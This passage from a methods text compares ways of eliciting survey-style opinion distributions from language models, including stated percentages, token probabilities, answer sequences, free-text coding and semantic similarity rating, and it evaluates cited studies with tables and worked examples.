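Both questions have the same correct answer for a given profile. If 60 per cent of people with that profile choose A, a randomly chosen person with that profile has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A. To estimate population shares, the researcher weights the answer for each profile by the profile's share of the population, as Argyle and colleagues did with token probabilities. If the model states 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent for a profile that makes up 70 per cent of the town, and 30, 35, 20 and 15 per cent for the rest, the weighted result is 51, 28, 13 and 8 per cent.

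The two questions can still draw different replies. Percentages for an individual express uncertainty, so they should become more concentrated as the profile gains detail, while percentages for a population describe real disagreement. A prompt can also blur this distinction. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked about "a typical respondent" from each country, which could push the percentages towards the typical answer.

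Asking for a single group-level answer takes only one call per question, but the model has to infer who belongs to the group. Averaging answers over personas takes more calls but lets the researcher set the mix of people.

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, asked 30 personas per group to state percentages and averaged the results. In a pilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, this matched human shares better than having each persona pick one option, and using 50 or 100 personas added little. When each persona picked one option, the picks were often concentrated on one answer, and several options got no votes. If the pilot used a temperature of 0, as the researchers report for their simulations, greedy decoding would account for some of that concentration.

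More detailed personas did not reliably help. On the General Social Survey, the total variation distance was 0.151 when the prompt gave only one attribute, such as the person's sex, compared with 0.163 for personas built from shopping histories and 0.169 for those built from film reviews. Personas based on people's answers to other questions in the same survey worked better, but a researcher can build those only after running part of the survey.

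### Thirty answers in a row

In a related method, the researcher asks the model to act as a sampler and write 30 answers in one reply, which might begin ABBBAABDDB. The researcher then counts how often each letter appears and divides by 30. This differs from asking the same question 30 times, because the model can balance each new letter against those it has already written.

Thirty answers give a coarse estimate. If 30 people were drawn at random from the tap-water population, their shares would differ from the true ones by about 0.12 on average. Meister and colleagues calculated the same kind of error for their own survey data and got 0.115. A model can get a smaller error by writing a balanced list instead of a random one. For example, a list of 14 As, 9 Bs, 4 Cs and 3 Ds is 0.017 from the human shares.

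A balanced list is good for estimating shares, but its 30 letters are not equivalent to answers from 30 independent respondents. Meister and colleagues found that the probability of heads in GPT-4's sequences of coin flips changed with the position of the flip.

Those sequences came from a test in which the prompt gave the model the correct distribution. It described a biased coin, including its probability of heads, and asked the model to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated bias. The results were much closer when the model wrote 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

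This is an easy test for stated percentages, since the model only has to repeat a number from the prompt. The result for token probabilities is more informative, because it shows that they can be badly wrong even when the prompt contains the answer. A poor survey result from token probabilities therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned little about public opinion.

### How the three methods compared on surveys

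Meister and colleagues then compared the methods on three sets of questions:

- OpinionQA, built from Pew polls, supplied 100 contentious questions. The targets were the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people.
- GlobalOpinionQA supplied 100 questions from two international surveys, chosen because countries disagreed strongly on them.
- NYT Book Opinions was new. The researchers showed 346 people summaries of books from a New York Times list and asked how likely they were to read each one, on a four-point scale. It covered 235 books and compared Democrats with Republicans and men with women.

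The prompts described the group in two ways. A persona prompt named the group, for example by asking for an answer from a group of Democrats. A few-shot prompt also gave the real percentage of the group that chose each answer on five related questions, which requires existing survey data on the group.

The table gives the total variation distance from the human shares, averaged over the three datasets and both kinds of prompt. Anthropic did not provide token probabilities for its models.

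| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

The equal-shares baseline scored 0.363. Every model beat that with stated percentages and with 30 answers, but every unscaled token-probability result was worse. A researcher using GPT-4 could therefore have concluded that it was much better or far worse than equal shares, depending only on how they read its answer. These are older models, from 2023 and early 2024.

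The averages hide large differences between the datasets. The next table shows the stated percentages of the two best models.

| Dataset | Equal shares | GPT-4, persona | GPT-4, few-shot | Opus, persona | Opus, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.381 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.238 | 0.146 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.486 | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.208 |
| NYT Book Opinions | 0.223 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.285 | 0.207 |

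On the book questions, the percentages that all five models stated under a persona prompt were less accurate than giving each answer option an equal share. Part of the problem was stereotyping. On average across the models, simulated Democrats had a 13 per cent chance of being "very unlikely" to read a book, compared with 33 per cent for real Democrats. Few-shot prompts narrowed this gap considerably.

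The human figures for the books are also rough, because only about 18 people from each group rated each book. For a split like the tap-water one, shares based on 18 people differ from the group's true shares by about 0.15 on average. Even a method that gave the true shares would score about 0.15, so the few-shot results of around 0.21 are better than they look.

### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

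Meister and colleagues call the difference between describing a distribution and sampling from it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the average distance from the human shares, the gap is

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{\mathcal{A}_{\text{sequence}}}{\mathcal{A}_{\text{stated}}} - 1$$

For GPT-4 this is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21 per cent. The other gaps range from 9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44 per cent for Claude Opus. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the smallest gap because its stated percentages were the least accurate, so a small gap isn't necessarily a good sign. If token probabilities replace the sequence in the formula, GPT-4's gap grows to 140 per cent.

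Some of the gap would exist even if the model sampled perfectly, because a sample of 30 answers is noisy. If GPT-4 had drawn 30 random answers from its own stated shares, its distance would have risen from 0.229 to roughly 0.26, a gap of about 12 per cent, assuming the two errors are independent. Sampling noise can't explain the much larger gap for token probabilities, because reading them involves no draws.

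Meister and colleagues recommend that anyone who needs individual answers from a model with a large gap ask it for percentages, then draw the answers with ordinary random-number software.

### What temperature scaling repaired

Temperature scaling halved GPT-4's distance, from 0.550 to 0.273, and brought GPT-3.5's distance almost level with that of its stated percentages. Much of the error in these two models therefore came from putting too much probability on too few answers.

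This comparison favours scaling, because Meister and colleagues chose the temperature for each dataset and type of prompt using the human answers that scaling was supposed to predict. The stated percentages were still more accurate, even though they were not adjusted using those answers.

Temperature scaling barely helped Llama 3 70B, which is odd. A high enough temperature makes any set of non-zero probabilities nearly equal, and equal shares scored 0.363. The best temperature should therefore have brought Llama's score to about 0.363 or lower, but the score was 0.469. Either the search stopped at too low a temperature, or some options had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise, so the result is weak evidence that Llama's probabilities can't be corrected.

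### Tests on newer models

Stated percentages were also more accurate than token probabilities in more recent models. *Speak vs. Know* repeated the comparison on the same three sources with persona prompts and six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average distance was 0.288 for stated percentages and about 0.51 for token probabilities. With persona prompts alone, the five older models had averaged about 0.28 for stated percentages, so the newer ones were no more accurate.

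Chen and colleagues compared stated percentages with single answers, which is closer to the choice most researchers face. Both prompts gave the same profile and asked about one person. They sampled at temperature 1, so greedy decoding can't explain the difference. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human shares, where lower is better.

| Model | US attitudes, single answers | US attitudes, percentages | World values, single answers | World values, percentages |
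|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Percentages won in all eight comparisons, although the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, and for Haiku on world values, leave out many invalid replies.

The gain was much smaller for individuals. On the values questions, taking the option with the highest stated probability raised Sonnet's accuracy from 23.6 to 27.7 per cent, but the demographic lookup table reached 38.8. The lookup table also forecast people's answers better than the models did when the full set of probabilities was scored.

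Asking for percentages also did not eliminate the models' exaggeration of differences between groups. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political leaning explains. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' answers they explained up to 67 per cent. On the American survey, Sonnet's median excess over the human figure, across traits and questions, was 8 percentage points with single answers and 10 with percentages. On the values questions, Llama 3.3 70B's excess fell from 14 points with single answers to 5 with percentages. Simulated answers can therefore match the national shares well and still make the country look far more divided than it is.

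The widest test is Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, which covers 20 datasets and 45 models. They used stated percentages for post-trained models after finding that these consistently beat token probabilities. Their score measures how much of the distance between equal shares $U$ and human shares $H$ a model's shares $M$ remove:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(H,M)}{\mathrm{TVD}(H,U)}\right)$$

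In the tap-water example, stated shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent are 0.05 from the human shares, and equal shares are 0.25 away, so the score is 80. Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance of equal shares from human shares across the whole dataset, which keeps the score stable on questions where people split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. On the same scale, GPT-4's average in the study by Meister and colleagues would be about 37.

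### Why stated shares can look too good

The main advantage of stated percentages is in how they are spread across the answers. *Speak vs. Know* compared each method's most likely answer with the most common human answer on the World Values Survey, giving partial credit for near misses, and found neither method consistently better. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.813 with token probabilities and 0.791 with stated percentages, while the other two models tested did slightly better with stated percentages. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37 per cent of the questions.

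In the six-model comparison, the researchers measured spread with a normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has the entire share and 1 when all options are equal. It averaged 0.75 for people, 0.32 for token probabilities and 0.85 for stated percentages. Stated percentages were much closer to the human spread than token probabilities were, but slightly too even.

As with token probabilities, a model that spreads its answers evenly scores well wherever people are evenly divided. OLMo 3.1 32B had probably seen almost no Mongolian text, yet Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions in how well it matched the model's stated percentages. The model scored 0.888 for Mongolia and 0.892 for the United States, where 1 is a perfect match. But giving every option an equal share scored 0.863 for Mongolia and 0.800 for the United States. The model improved on equal shares by 0.025 for Mongolia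 and 0.092 for the United States, which is a more believable picture of what it knows.

The same caution applies to the earlier work by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, which reports an average match of 0.862 for GPT-5 across the same countries on 144 questions. To judge whether that is high, we would need the average for equal shares. Differences between prompts are easier to interpret. For China, naming the country in an English prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.835 to 0.895. Adding real answer shares from China and translating the prompt into Chinese raised it to 0.904.

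*Speak vs. Know* proposes mixing the two methods, with a weight $w$ on the token probabilities:

$$M(k) = w\,M_{\text{token}}(k) + (1-w)\,M_{\text{stated}}(k)$$

The weight is chosen so that the mixture usually keeps the favourite from the token probabilities. This raised agreement on the favourite from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent, but also increased the distance from the human shares from 0.288 to 0.338. The trade-off makes sense for describing what the model itself would answer, but not for estimating public opinion.

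Consistency can also make a model's estimates look accurate, even when another model would give very different ones. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 American airports. When asked repeatedly, each model soon gave the highest probabilities to the same few airports, but those airports differed between models. Even among Llama models, answers varied more between models of different sizes than they did when the prompt to a single model changed.

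### Recalled results and informed guesses

Survey organisations publish their results as percentages, so a model asked for percentages may simply recall a table from its training text. The method would then look accurate on old questions, but a researcher could infer little from that about how it would do on a new one.

Hu and colleagues argue that asking for a distribution without examples largely avoids the problem of recall. This argument isn't convincing for surveys whose results are published as distributions. Chen and colleagues used only American data from 2016 onwards, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. They also note that recall would improve the overall shares but not the predictions for individuals, which is the pattern they found.

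Meister and colleagues collected the book ratings for the study, so the models could not have seen the results, which makes the ratings a partial check on whether recall helped elsewhere. Stated percentages did worst on the book ratings relative to equal shares, as one would expect if it had. But book preferences may also be harder to predict from party or sex than political views are, and the human figures are noisier. A cleaner test would use a survey whose results came out after the model's training ended.

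A second objection is that the model is only guessing what other people think. Meister and colleagues had people do the same task on OpinionQA and the book questions, with four guessers per question. The human guesses had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4, 0.219 for Claude Opus and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. People were not significantly better at guessing their own group's answers than another group's.

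Meister and colleagues conclude that the models improve little on a weak standard, since nobody would replace a survey with a few strangers' guesses about its result. But the models are somewhat better than those strangers and far cheaper. Stated percentages are therefore useful for planning a survey, for example to find questions on which almost everyone is likely to agree, but not for replacing one.

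### What a list of percentages leaves out

The percentages a model states are a single estimate, and drawing more simulated people from them does not make that estimate more accurate. Suppose the model states that 50 per cent of people are very confident in their water, the true figure is 45 per cent, and a researcher draws 10,000 answers from the model's estimate. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, although the estimate is off by five points, because the formula accounts only for random variation in the draws and not for the model's own error.

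Whole percentages are precise enough for most purposes, and rounding matters mainly for rare answers. If a model writes only multiples of five, the total variation distance on a four-option question can grow by at most 0.05, but a view held by 1 per cent of people will appear as either 0 or 5 per cent. Meister and colleagues chose total variation distance partly because the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite when a model gives zero to an answer that some people chose. Averaging over personas reduces rounding error only if the personas' errors differ.

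The larger loss is that percentages for each question don't show how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose the model states that 25 per cent of people distrust their tap water and 40 per cent buy bottled water. The proportion who do both could be anything from 0 to 25 per cent.

Asking for percentages separately for each persona recovers part of the link. For two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ and a profile $X$,

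$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[Y_1 \mid X],\,E[Y_2 \mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2 \mid X)\big]$$

The first term is the link between answers that comes from differences between profiles, such as older people both trusting the water more and buying fewer bottles. The second is the link between answers among people with the same profile, and drawing each answer separately from the stated percentages sets it to zero. The first term may be too large, because the models in the study by Chen and colleagues strongly exaggerated group differences.

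A researcher can also ask the model directly for the percentage of people who would give each combination of answers. For the four tap-water answers and a yes-or-no question about bottled water, the model would have to state eight percentages, which is manageable. Ten questions with four options each have more than a million combinations, so for a whole questionnaire the researcher needs simulated or real respondents who answer every question.

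## Letting the model answer freely and classifying the text

In open-ended classification, the model answers freely, so it can give a reason, a condition or a refusal that a letter or a percentage couldn't express. But assigning that answer to one of the survey's options adds its own measurement errors.

### The two steps

The researcher first decides whether to show the model the answer options. If the options are shown, the reply to the tap-water question might be "I'd go with B, somewhat confident, because the town tests it every month", and the classifier only has to find the chosen option in the text. Without them, the classifier has to interpret a reply such as the earlier one about water that tastes odd in summer.

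When a model answers freely, there is no list of options whose order could influence the answer. If a language model then classifies the answer, the order of the categories in its prompt can still matter. For this reason, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses*, shuffled the categories in every classification prompt.

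Researchers use five main kinds of classifier:

- String matching searches the reply for the letter or words of an option.
- The model that wrote the reply can read it again, with the options, and pick one.
- A separate language model can act as a judge and do the same job.
- A trained classifier is a model that researchers have adjusted on replies labelled by hand.
- Text embeddings turn the reply and a reference sentence for each option into lists of numbers, so that software can calculate which sentence is closest in meaning.

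### Finding the option in a reply

Wang and colleagues needed a reliable classifier to measure how often first tokens and written answers disagree. They showed five models the questions with their answer options, labelled 414 replies from each model by hand (2,070 in total), and tested several classification methods on a fifth of these replies.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
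| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, four examples in the prompt | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

Mistral 7B had also written a fifth of the replies. Without fine-tuning, it classified its own replies less accurately than those of any other model, so having written them evidently didn't help.

The 99 per cent comes from favourable conditions. The training and test replies came from the same five models answering the same set of questions, so most test questions had probably appeared in training with another model's answer. When a reply named two options, such as "a little" or "a lot" more positively, Wang and colleagues accepted either one as correct.

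String matching did badly here because it looked for a capital letter followed by a full stop, so it missed refusals in plain words and answers that gave only the text of an option. It was right 25 per cent of the time on the smallest Llama 2 model, which refused most often.

Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, found that a word-matching rule did better overall than all the small classifiers they trained. For each option, the rule calculated the fraction of its label and words that occurred in the reply, then chose the option with the highest fraction. If there was a tie or no match, the reply counted as unclassifiable. The test used 2,047 replies to a psychological questionnaire and two knowledge tests, written by models ranging from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3 Pro. On the questionnaire, the rule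 and the best trained classifier both scored 96 per cent.

Differences in their data help reconcile the two studies. Stroligo and colleagues trained their classifiers mostly on artificial replies made by filling options into templates, while Wang and colleagues used real ones. Stroligo and colleagues also discarded the replies on which their human annotators disagreed. These made up just under a tenth of the replies and included some of the hardest cases.

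Their rule can still fail on ordinary survey options. If the tap-water options aren't labeled with letters, the reply "I'm not very confident in it" contains every word of both "not very confident" and "very confident". The two options tie, so the rule discards a clear answer. Before using string matching, a researcher should check whether all the words of one option appear in another.

### Interpreting an answer written without a list

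String matching works poorly when the model hasn't seen the options, because its reply may share no words with them. The best evidence on how well models can classify such replies comes from answers written by people. Von der Heyde and colleagues had language models sort 5,072 German answers about why people take part in a survey into 22 categories, and compared the results with those of expert human coders.

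GPT-4o scored a macro F1 of 0.67 when the prompt gave only the category names, 0.69 with descriptions and 0.71 with one example of each category. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral NeMo, two smaller models, scored between 0.34 and 0.58. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 4,048 hand-coded answers raised its score to 0.87. An older machine-learning method, trained on a similar number of hand-coded answers in an earlier study, had also scored higher than GPT-4o did without fine-tuning.

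These models are from 2024, and 22 categories are many more than a typical survey question has. The topic also matters. Von der Heyde and colleagues cite a British study by Mellon and colleagues in which language models did better than conventional classifiers at sorting answers about the country's most important issue into about 50 categories. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human labels almost perfectly when it only had to tell agreement from disagreement in essays.

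In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) compared language models with text embeddings for rating 69 test answers on five-point scales. The answers covered subjects such as satisfaction and trust. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly the expected rating 87 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 83 per cent, and the embedding method between 65 and 77 per cent, depending on the embedding model and settings.

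Vera Pichardo nevertheless argues for embeddings, because a model that rates its own text is like a student marking their own exam. In another test with 345 answers, the variance of the errors was 0.21 for a language model's ratings and 0.87 for embeddings. Vera Pichardo takes the smaller variance as a sign of bias, but a rater that is right more often will normally have a smaller error variance too. The variance was also nearly the same when a separate model did the rating, with GPT-4o judging text by Claude. The stronger argument against the language models is that their errors leaned in one direction, because such errors shift the share of answers in each category.

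### How coding errors change the shares

Suppose a model's free answers match the human population exactly, so that 45 per cent mean A, 30 per cent B, 15 per cent C and 10 per cent D. The classifier's only error is coding a fifth of the B answers as A, perhaps because it treats "I trust it, mostly" as full confidence. A fifth of 30 is 6, so the coded shares are 51, 24, 15 and 10 per cent. The classifier is 94 per cent accurate, and the total variation distance between the coded and human shares is 0.06.

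In general, if $T(j)$ is the share of answers that mean option $j$, and $C(k \mid j)$ is the fraction of those that the classifier codes as $k$, the coded share of option $k$ is

$$M(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} C(k \mid j)\,T(j)$$

The number of answers does not appear in this formula, so adding simulated respondents makes the result more precise but does not remove the error. Errors cancel only if the classifier moves as many answers from A to B as from B to A, which equal error rates don't guarantee. If the classifier also codes a fifth of the A answers as B, A loses 9 points and gains 6, which leaves A at 42 per cent and B at 33.

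Coding every answer several times doesn't help either. When von der Heyde and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice on the same answers, the two sets of codes agreed almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.99 out of 1), but both were wrong in much the same way. Without fine-tuning, the model put far too few answers into the catch-all category "other", so the share of answers in each category differed from the human coders' results.

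The total variation distance between the coded and the intended shares can't exceed the classifier's error rate, because each misclassified answer moves only one answer's worth of share. The distance is at most 0.01 for a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate, but could reach 0.30 for one that is 70 per cent accurate.

A researcher can correct the shares by checking a random sample of the coded answers by hand. In the first example, the check would show that about 88 per cent of the answers coded A mean A and the rest mean B. Since 88 per cent of 51 is 45, this recovers the intended share. The sample has to come from the same question and answering model, because a different style of writing can produce different errors.

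### Answers that fit no option

Some answers can't be coded confidently. Dropping them carries the same risk as discarding the probability of tokens such as "Sure", because they may be distributed across the options differently from the rest. People in the middle of a scale probably give vague answers more often. Suppose the classifier can't place 40 per cent of the answers that mean B or C, such as "it's all right, I suppose". Dropping them removes 12 points from B and 6 from C, and rescaling the rest gives 55, 22, 11 and 12 per cent. The town now looks more sharply divided than it is, and the distance from the human shares is 0.12, twice that of the coding error above.

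The losses can be very uneven across categories. Von der Heyde and colleagues' human coders filed replies such as "don't know" or a row of question marks under "no reason". GPT-4o failed to give a code to more than 60 per cent of the answers in that category, but coded nearly all the others.

Forcing the classifier to choose hides vague answers by assigning them all to whichever option it favours. It is safer to include an "unclear" category and report how many answers fall into it. The researcher can also calculate how far the result would move if all the unclear answers belonged to one option. Here they make up 18 per cent of answers, so the share of A could be anywhere from 45 to 63 per cent.

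### Semantic similarity rating

Another way to handle an ambiguous answer is to divide it among several options. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, called semantic similarity rating, in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. In their example, a simulated shopper would "probably" buy a product, an answer that could be a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale.

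The researcher first writes a reference sentence for each point on the scale. For the tap-water question, these might run from "I drink it without a second thought" to "I would never drink it". The simulated respondent then answers freely, and an embedding model turns the answer and each reference sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector of the answer and $\mathbf{a}_k$ that of the reference sentence for option $k$, their cosine similarity is

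$$s_k = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{a}_k}{|\mathbf{r}|\,|\mathbf{a}_k|}$$

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Suppose the similarities for A to D are 0.62, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.55. Simply rescaling them to sum to one would give 25, 29, 24 and 22 per cent, which is almost flat, because sentences about the same subject are all fairly similar even when they express opposite views. Maier and colleagues therefore subtract the lowest similarity first:

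$$M(k) = \frac{s_k - s_{\min}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s_j - s_{\min})}$$

The differences are 0.07, 0.15, 0.03 and 0, so the answer counts as 28 per cent A, 60 per cent B, 12 per cent C and 0 per cent D. Maier and colleagues repeat the calculation with six sets of reference sentences, average the results for each answer, and then average over all the simulated respondents.

The method itself adds spread. If every simulated respondent gave this same answer, the totals would still be 28, 60, 12 and 0 per cent. Their distance from the human shares would be 0.30, compared with 0.70 if a classifier coded every answer as B, so the score would improve by 0.40 even though the respondents all agreed.

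The choice of reference sentences also matters. In a pilot of Vera Pichardo's version of the method with 17 test answers, the rate of exact matches was 29 percentage points higher with everyday sentences than with formal survey language, a difference of about five answers.

### The product surveys

Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 American surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 participants in total. Participants had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy each product. For each participant, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play a shopper with the same age, sex, income and other known details, and gave the models the product as an image or a text description.

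The researchers compared three ways of getting a rating. The model either gave a number directly, wrote a short answer that the same model then rated in a new conversation with examples to guide it, or wrote a short answer that was scored using semantic similarity rating.

They used two scores. The ranking score is the correlation between the products' average simulated and human ratings, as a percentage of the highest correlation one could expect given the noise in the human data. They estimated that maximum by repeatedly splitting each survey's participants into halves and comparing the two halves. The share score is 1 minus the largest gap between the running totals of the simulated and human shares, so 1 is a perfect match.

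| Model and product format | Ranking: direct | Ranking: self-rated text | Ranking: similarity | Shares: direct | Shares: self-rated text | Shares: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | 81.7% | 84.7% | 90.2% | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, text | 89.6% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Gemini, image | 80.2% | 92.1% | 90.6% | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Gemini, text | 67.5% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

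Similarity rating came closest to the human shares in all four rows. When asked for a number, the models nearly always gave 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5. Free answers did not cluster in the middle of the scale this way, even when the same model rated them afterwards.

The rankings are less clear. Similarity rating was best in only one row, and a company with only text descriptions would have done better using GPT-4o's direct ratings to find its most popular idea. The best-known result, 90 per cent of human test–retest reliability, corresponds to a plain correlation of 0.72 between the simulated and human averages.

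One of their further experiments shows that a good share score can mean little. Leaving out the shoppers' personal details raised Gemini's share score with product images from 0.80 to 0.91 but lowered its ranking score from 90.6 to 15.5 per cent. People rated nearly all the products at about 4 on average, so a model that rates every product about the same gets the shares right but gives the company almost no useful information.

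The researchers wrote and adjusted the reference sentences by hand for these same 57 surveys, and acknowledge that the sentences might work less well elsewhere. In a single test on another question, how relevant the product was, Gemini's results were again mixed. Similarity rating had a better share score than self-rated text (0.81 against 0.62) but a worse ranking score (82 against 91 per cent). The researchers did not ask any model for percentages, so the study doesn't show whether similarity rating beats a verbalised distribution.

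Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, and the other two for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products. Both companies would benefit if simulated shoppers could replace consumer panels. The method's code is public, so other researchers can test it on their own surveys. An independent test with reference sentences fixed in advance would be more useful than further results on these products.

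### The argument for open answers

Few simulation studies let the model answer freely. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 simulation studies in *Too Open for Opinion?* and found that 11 included any free text and only 4 relied mainly on it. They argue that restricting the answers wastes what language models do best, and they draw on decades of research into open-ended questions in surveys of people.

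Their main argument is that a list of options limits what a survey can find. Someone who doesn't drink tap water because their building has old pipes may fully trust the town's supply, and no answer from A to D records that. Free answers can reveal views the researcher had not thought of, and they avoid steering the model towards the researcher's categories. They can also show that a model has misunderstood the question, which makes them useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it.

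Ma and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that the reasons in an answer help show whether the model has captured the persona. A model told to play a conservative can give typical conservative reasons for an answer that the real person would never have chosen.

Their position paper has no experiments, and they openly acknowledge the obstacles. The largest is the shortage of human free-text answers to compare with. Most surveys use closed questions, and the format changes what people say. In Pew Research Center's election poll, offering a list of answers raised the share choosing the economy by 23 points, so a model whose free answers matched people's free answers perfectly would appear to be 23 points off when compared with the closed result.

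Collecting open answers from people and coding them with the same classifier would remove the difference in format, but not necessarily the classifier's bias, because people and models write differently. Maier and colleagues found that participants' comments were often as short as "It's good", while simulated shoppers discussed price, ease of use and side effects. A classifier can make different errors on the two kinds of text, so a researcher needs a hand-coded sample of each.

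Researchers using this method also have more choices to make, including which categories and classifier to use and how to treat vague answers. Ma and colleagues warn that such choices can dramatically change the findings. The obvious safeguard is to settle them before looking at the human results.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Von der Heyde and colleagues paid between 10 and 20 euros for each run of GPT-4o over their 5,072 answers, and about 60 euros to fine-tune and use the model. Human work is the expensive part, though the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that 80 labelled replies can be enough when the options are shown.

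### Open, closed and scaled answers to the same questions

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* directly compares three answer formats. Each of 158 questions about gender from the Pew polls was put to three small post-trained models in every format. The closed version listed the options. The scaled version turned each option into a statement and asked how strongly the model agreed with it. The open version had no options, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, assigned the free answers to the original options.

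The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance from the human shares, where lower is better. This distance is the square root of the divergence that Chen and colleagues used.

| Model | Closed | Scaled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Open answers were furthest from the human shares for all three models, and the formats rank in the same order by Wasserstein distance. The paper's overall figures don't support its description of open answers as falling between the other two formats.

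The researchers point out that the success of the scaled format is partly an artefact. They averaged the model's agreement with each statement and rescaled the averages to sum to one, so a statement the model somewhat agrees with gets a share even if the model would never choose it. Suppose a model would always choose A for the tap-water question, and its agreement with the four statements is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Rescaling gives shares of 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent. The total variation distance between these and the human shares is only 0.075, while the distance for the model's actual choices would be 0.55.

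The closed format probably also benefited from combining results across six orders of the options, which evens out the shares. On the four-option questions, which make up most of the set, Gemma's distance for any single order was between 0.547 and 0.568, about the same as its overall distance for open answers.

The open results also include the classifier's errors. The researchers inspected random samples of Qwen's labels but report no accuracy figure, so the size of these errors is unknown. When a model took a neutral position that the original options didn't include, Qwen labelled the answer "refused". The human answers came from the closed survey, so comparing models with humans favours the closed format.

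In the same study, letting the models answer freely changed which one appeared to stereotype most. The researchers also used short stories about a man and a woman that don't reveal, for example, who is bad at mathematics. On a scale from 0 (no stereotyping) to 100 (always choosing the stereotype), Mistral scored 16.4 with listed options, the highest of the three models, and 1.4 with open answers, the lowest. Gemma's score changed little, from 10.8 to 9.2, but was the highest with open answers.

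Mistral's score fell mainly because its free-text answers more often named neither person. They did so in 97.5 per cent of these cases, compared with 63.5 per cent when the model picked from a list that included "unknown". The free-text result is the relevant one for someone studying what users will read, but it doesn't show that the stereotype has gone, because the same model still produces it when it has to pick from a list.

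## The four kinds of method tested side by side

The comparisons so far each covered two or three elicitation methods, using different surveys and models. In a study published in July 2026, Ahnert and colleagues tested all four kinds of method on the same people, questions and models.

### Eight methods, four surveys and ten models

They ran eight methods:

- Three used token probabilities. One read the first token as it came, one blocked every token that didn't belong to an option, and one read the token after the fixed opening "My answer is".
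- Two used constrained output. With restricted choice, the model could write only one of the options. With restricted reasoning, it had to write out its reasoning first.
- One asked for a verbalised distribution.
- Two let the model answer freely and then had the same model classify its text, either as a single option or as percentages for all the options.

Three of the four surveys asked people how they had voted. The fourth was a Pew poll with questions about social and cultural change.

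| Survey | People | Questions | Options | Macro F1 of shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vote, 2016 | 4,270 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| German vote, 2017 | 1,976 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| German vote, 2025 | 6,771 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| US attitudes, 2021 | 500 | 7 | 5, ordered | 0.20 |

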